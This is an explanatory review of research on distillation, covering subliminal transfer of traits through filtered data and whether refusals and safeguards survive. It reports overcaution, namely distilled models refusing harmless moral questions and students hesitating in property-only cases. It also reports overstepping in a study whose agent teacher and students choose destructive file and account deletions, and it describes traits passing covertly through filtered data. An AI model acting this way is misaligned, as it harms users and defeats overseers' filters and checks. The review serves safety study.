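Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of Qwen3-32B that differed in how readily they accepted harm to people. They trained both on the same 22 unfinished sentences, such as "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". One version learned to finish that sentence by holding the change until the risk was gone, and the other by going ahead. Neither version's scores for knowledge, following instructions or refusing harmful requests changed significantly.

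Both versions and the original model then answered questions from a pool of 16,364 in science, technology and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version could answer correctly, with one correct answer from each teacher. The three files therefore contained the same questions and no harmful requests or refusals. Three smaller models, one from the teachers' own Qwen family and two from other families, trained on each file and then took ManagerBench, a test in which a model running a business operation must choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. They chose to avoid the harm this often:

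| Student | Before training (%) | Harm-accepting teacher (%) | Original teacher (%) | Harm-avoiding teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

Training on the harm-accepting teacher's answers left two of the students slightly more cautious than before, apparently because Qwen3-32B's answers tend to make these students more cautious anyway. The fairer comparison is between the two altered teachers, whose students differ by 15 to 28 percentage points. When Tang and Yen repeated the training twice for two of the students, the differences were 17 to 23 points. But with teachers made from a Mistral model, they were only about 14, 6 and 0 points.

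Part of the signal was in about 2% of the tokens, at positions where the two teachers would have continued differently. These were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these tokens out of the loss reduced the difference from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random tokens didn't reduce it. The difference also remained when another model paraphrased the answers, and when the students wrote the answers themselves and the teachers only graded them.

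Tang and Yen deliberately created the contrast between the teachers, so their experiment shows that a disposition can pass to a student through correct science answers, but not how much two ordinary teachers would differ in the dispositions they pass on.

### Traits that pass through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). The teacher gets a standing instruction that it loves pandas, for example. It then continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes any reply containing anything but numbers. A student made from the same original model as the teacher trains on 10,000 of these replies, and a control student trains on numbers from a teacher without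 the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the first student says "panda" more often than the control.

The effect can be very large, but it is erratic. Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers after training on ordinary numbers, but in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Trump. Yet students named some animals less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured them. Gemma showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none.

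Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem for a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher. In outline, let d be the change in weights that produced the teacher, and let J be a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. For small changes and a squared-error loss,

teacher's outputs − student's outputs ≈ J d

student's first step = η Jᵀ J d

overlap of that step with d = η |J d|²

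Here η is the learning rate. A square can't be negative, so the student's first step never goes against the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about.

Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same two weights, and the teacher's training raised only its second weight, by 2. If an output rises by 1 per unit of the first weight and by 0.5 per unit of the second, the teacher's output is higher by 1. One step of training towards this output, with learning rate η, raises the student's first weight by η and its second by η/2. The student's weights have moved partly in the same direction as the teacher's, even though the output doesn't show what the second weight is for. In a model with a different starting point, the same weight would probably do something else.

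The theorem covers only one small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may lose this alignment once the teacher has moved far from the shared start. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the later steps in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. They gave it three extra outputs with no meaning and trained the student only to match the teacher's values for those outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of real digits, where guessing would give 10%. In 78% of its steps, the student moved slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. When the researchers removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the three extra outputs as well as before.

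### How robust is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and often when the test used a different system prompt from training.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected the first of these claims in November, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. After training on 25,800 replies from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest LoRA setting named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 replies, however, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a small file many times didn't have the same effect. A developer therefore can't rely on full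 fine-tuning to keep out a teacher's preferences, especially with a large file. Most of these studies concern simple preferences, and Feng and colleagues leave open which more complex behaviours pass in this way.

A shared starting point helps a student pick up its teacher's preferences, but it isn't essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students favoured the animal more than any control student did, by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% of students favoured it more than any control student did, by a median of 0.8 points.

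A teacher's traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers, which helps explain Tang and Yen's results. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher that preferred, say, the United Kingdom answered Alpaca's instructions. A filter removed every answer that referred to the country, but students from other families still picked up the preference. Later investigators found that the remaining answers contained subtle traces of it that people and language models could often identify.

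The same can happen with dangerous habits. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a Llama model to delete files and accounts when milder actions were available. This teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as listing directories, and the researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it. A student trained on the rest chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% before training, though the three training runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of this teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers' plans. Dang and colleagues warn that filtering can leave a pattern across the remaining data that no single example shows.

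### Do safeguards survive?

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that models distilled without permission are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of American models, but it published no measurements. The claim is certainly right about safeguards outside the model, such as a separate program that screens requests, because the answers don't contain them. A student can copy refusals, but only if the training file includes some. The campaigns Anthropic described mostly targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, where Claude seldom has a reason to refuse.

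The closest public measurements are of models that DeepSeek distilled from its own R1. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models before and after this training. After it, the models were generally less likely to refuse risky questions or answer them responsibly, although some also gave fewer harmful answers. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled reasoning models produced stereotypes in response to harmless prompts more often than ordinary instruction-tuned models did (10.5% against 4.9%). The distilled models leaked less private information but refused far too many harmless moral questions.

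Refusals can also carry over in a weaker form. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student refused depended heavily on the opening sentence of its reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the decision to refuse developed more gradually. The paper suggests that the student may have learned to imitate deliberation without fully learning to deliberate.

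Tang and Yen's experiment is a cleaner test of what happens when the file contains no refusals. After training on the original teacher's science answers, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 48.9% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, up from 34.1%. But Ministral's rate fell from 68.0% to 57.7%, and Granite's from 32.7% to 24.6%. Since the same file strengthened two students' safeguards, Anthropic's further suggestion that distillation can strip out many protections entirely is too strong as a general rule. But these students had already learned to refuse. A base model starts with few such safeguards, and a file of coding answers probably won't add many.

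Even training on a teacher's safety answers doesn't always make a student safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained three students on a teacher's answers to attempts to get around its safeguards, and all three became easier to manipulate. When the training data contained only simple refusals, two students became safer, but the third still got worse. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), one of DeepSeek's distilled models gained 25.3% in safety from training on Qwen3-8B's answers, but its reasoning deteriorated.

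### What decides which traits pass

These findings conflict less if we separate traits by how often they affect the teacher's answers. A general attitude to risk can slightly influence the wording of thousands of answers, and a student trained on them picks it up. A refusal affects only the answers to certain requests. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested an extreme case, with teachers that refused almost every time a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on the token probabilities could inherit substantially more.

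If the training file shows the behaviour, a student from a different model family can still learn it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave teacher models harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian dishes whenever food came up, and trained students from another family on transcripts that showed them. The students learned the quirks, which were generally much harder to find in the students than in the teachers with tools that inspect a model's internal workings. Similarity between the models matters most when the text contains almost no trace of the trait.

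Whoever writes the instructions also strongly influences which values the student learns. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions to pass Chinese censorship, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from banned topics. A student trained on those answers would learn DeepSeek's priorities from text that Claude wrote.

### A judgement without its boundary

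Suppose the training data contains the question "How do I make chlorine gas?" and the teacher's refusal. This example shows that the teacher refused one request, but not which others it would refuse. A student could fit the example by refusing to help with poisonous gases, by refusing every question about chlorine, or by refusing anything that begins with "How do I make". To learn which requests to refuse, the student also needs examples of similar requests that the teacher answers, such as "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?"

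If the teacher refuses every request above 0.7 on a danger scale from 0 to 1, and the training data contains only an answered request at 0.3 and a refused one at 0.9, the student's boundary could end up anywhere between those two points. More requests in that range would help the student learn the teacher's boundary, but more answers to the same two requests wouldn't, because the teacher would answer the first and refuse the second every time.

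Extra answers to the same instruction are useful near the boundary between requests the teacher answers and requests it refuses. A real teacher may refuse such a request 60% of the time, but a single sample shows only a refusal or only an answer. Ranked answers can also show that a partial answer with a warning is better than either a refusal or full instructions.

Tang and Yen's results show that learning from a harm-avoiding teacher can make students hesitate when they should act. ManagerBench includes cases in which only property is at risk and the sensible choice is to go ahead. The students did so less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 93.5% to 85.4% and Granite from 94.7% to 81.7%. The teacher had also become more hesitant in these cases, so the students may have copied its behavior accurately. But students don't always pick up a teacher's hesitancy. In *SafeSteer* (2026),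 the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but a student that learned from it by on-policy distillation didn't start refusing them.

There seems to be no experiment that varies only the number of answers per instruction and then measures where the student begins to refuse. The nearest is another test by Tang and Yen, who gave four of their distilled students further safety training. They used matched prompts, once with single safe answers and once with preference pairs and DPO. The share of harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, that succeeded was:

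| Student and its earlier teacher | Before (%) | Single answers (%) | Preference pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 21.0 | 60.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting | 20.5 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, original | 9.0 | 64.5 | 0.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, harm-accepting | 7.0 | 61.0 | 0.5 |

This is weaker evidence than it looks for also showing the student a rejected answer. Training on single answers lowered accuracy on science questions by 13 to 27 points, while training on pairs hardly changed it, so the single answers evidently did damage unrelated to boundaries. It is also unclear whether the pairs put the boundary in the right place, because after training on them, the Granite student of the original teacher went ahead in only 68.7% of the cases where nobody could be hurt, down from 86.2%.
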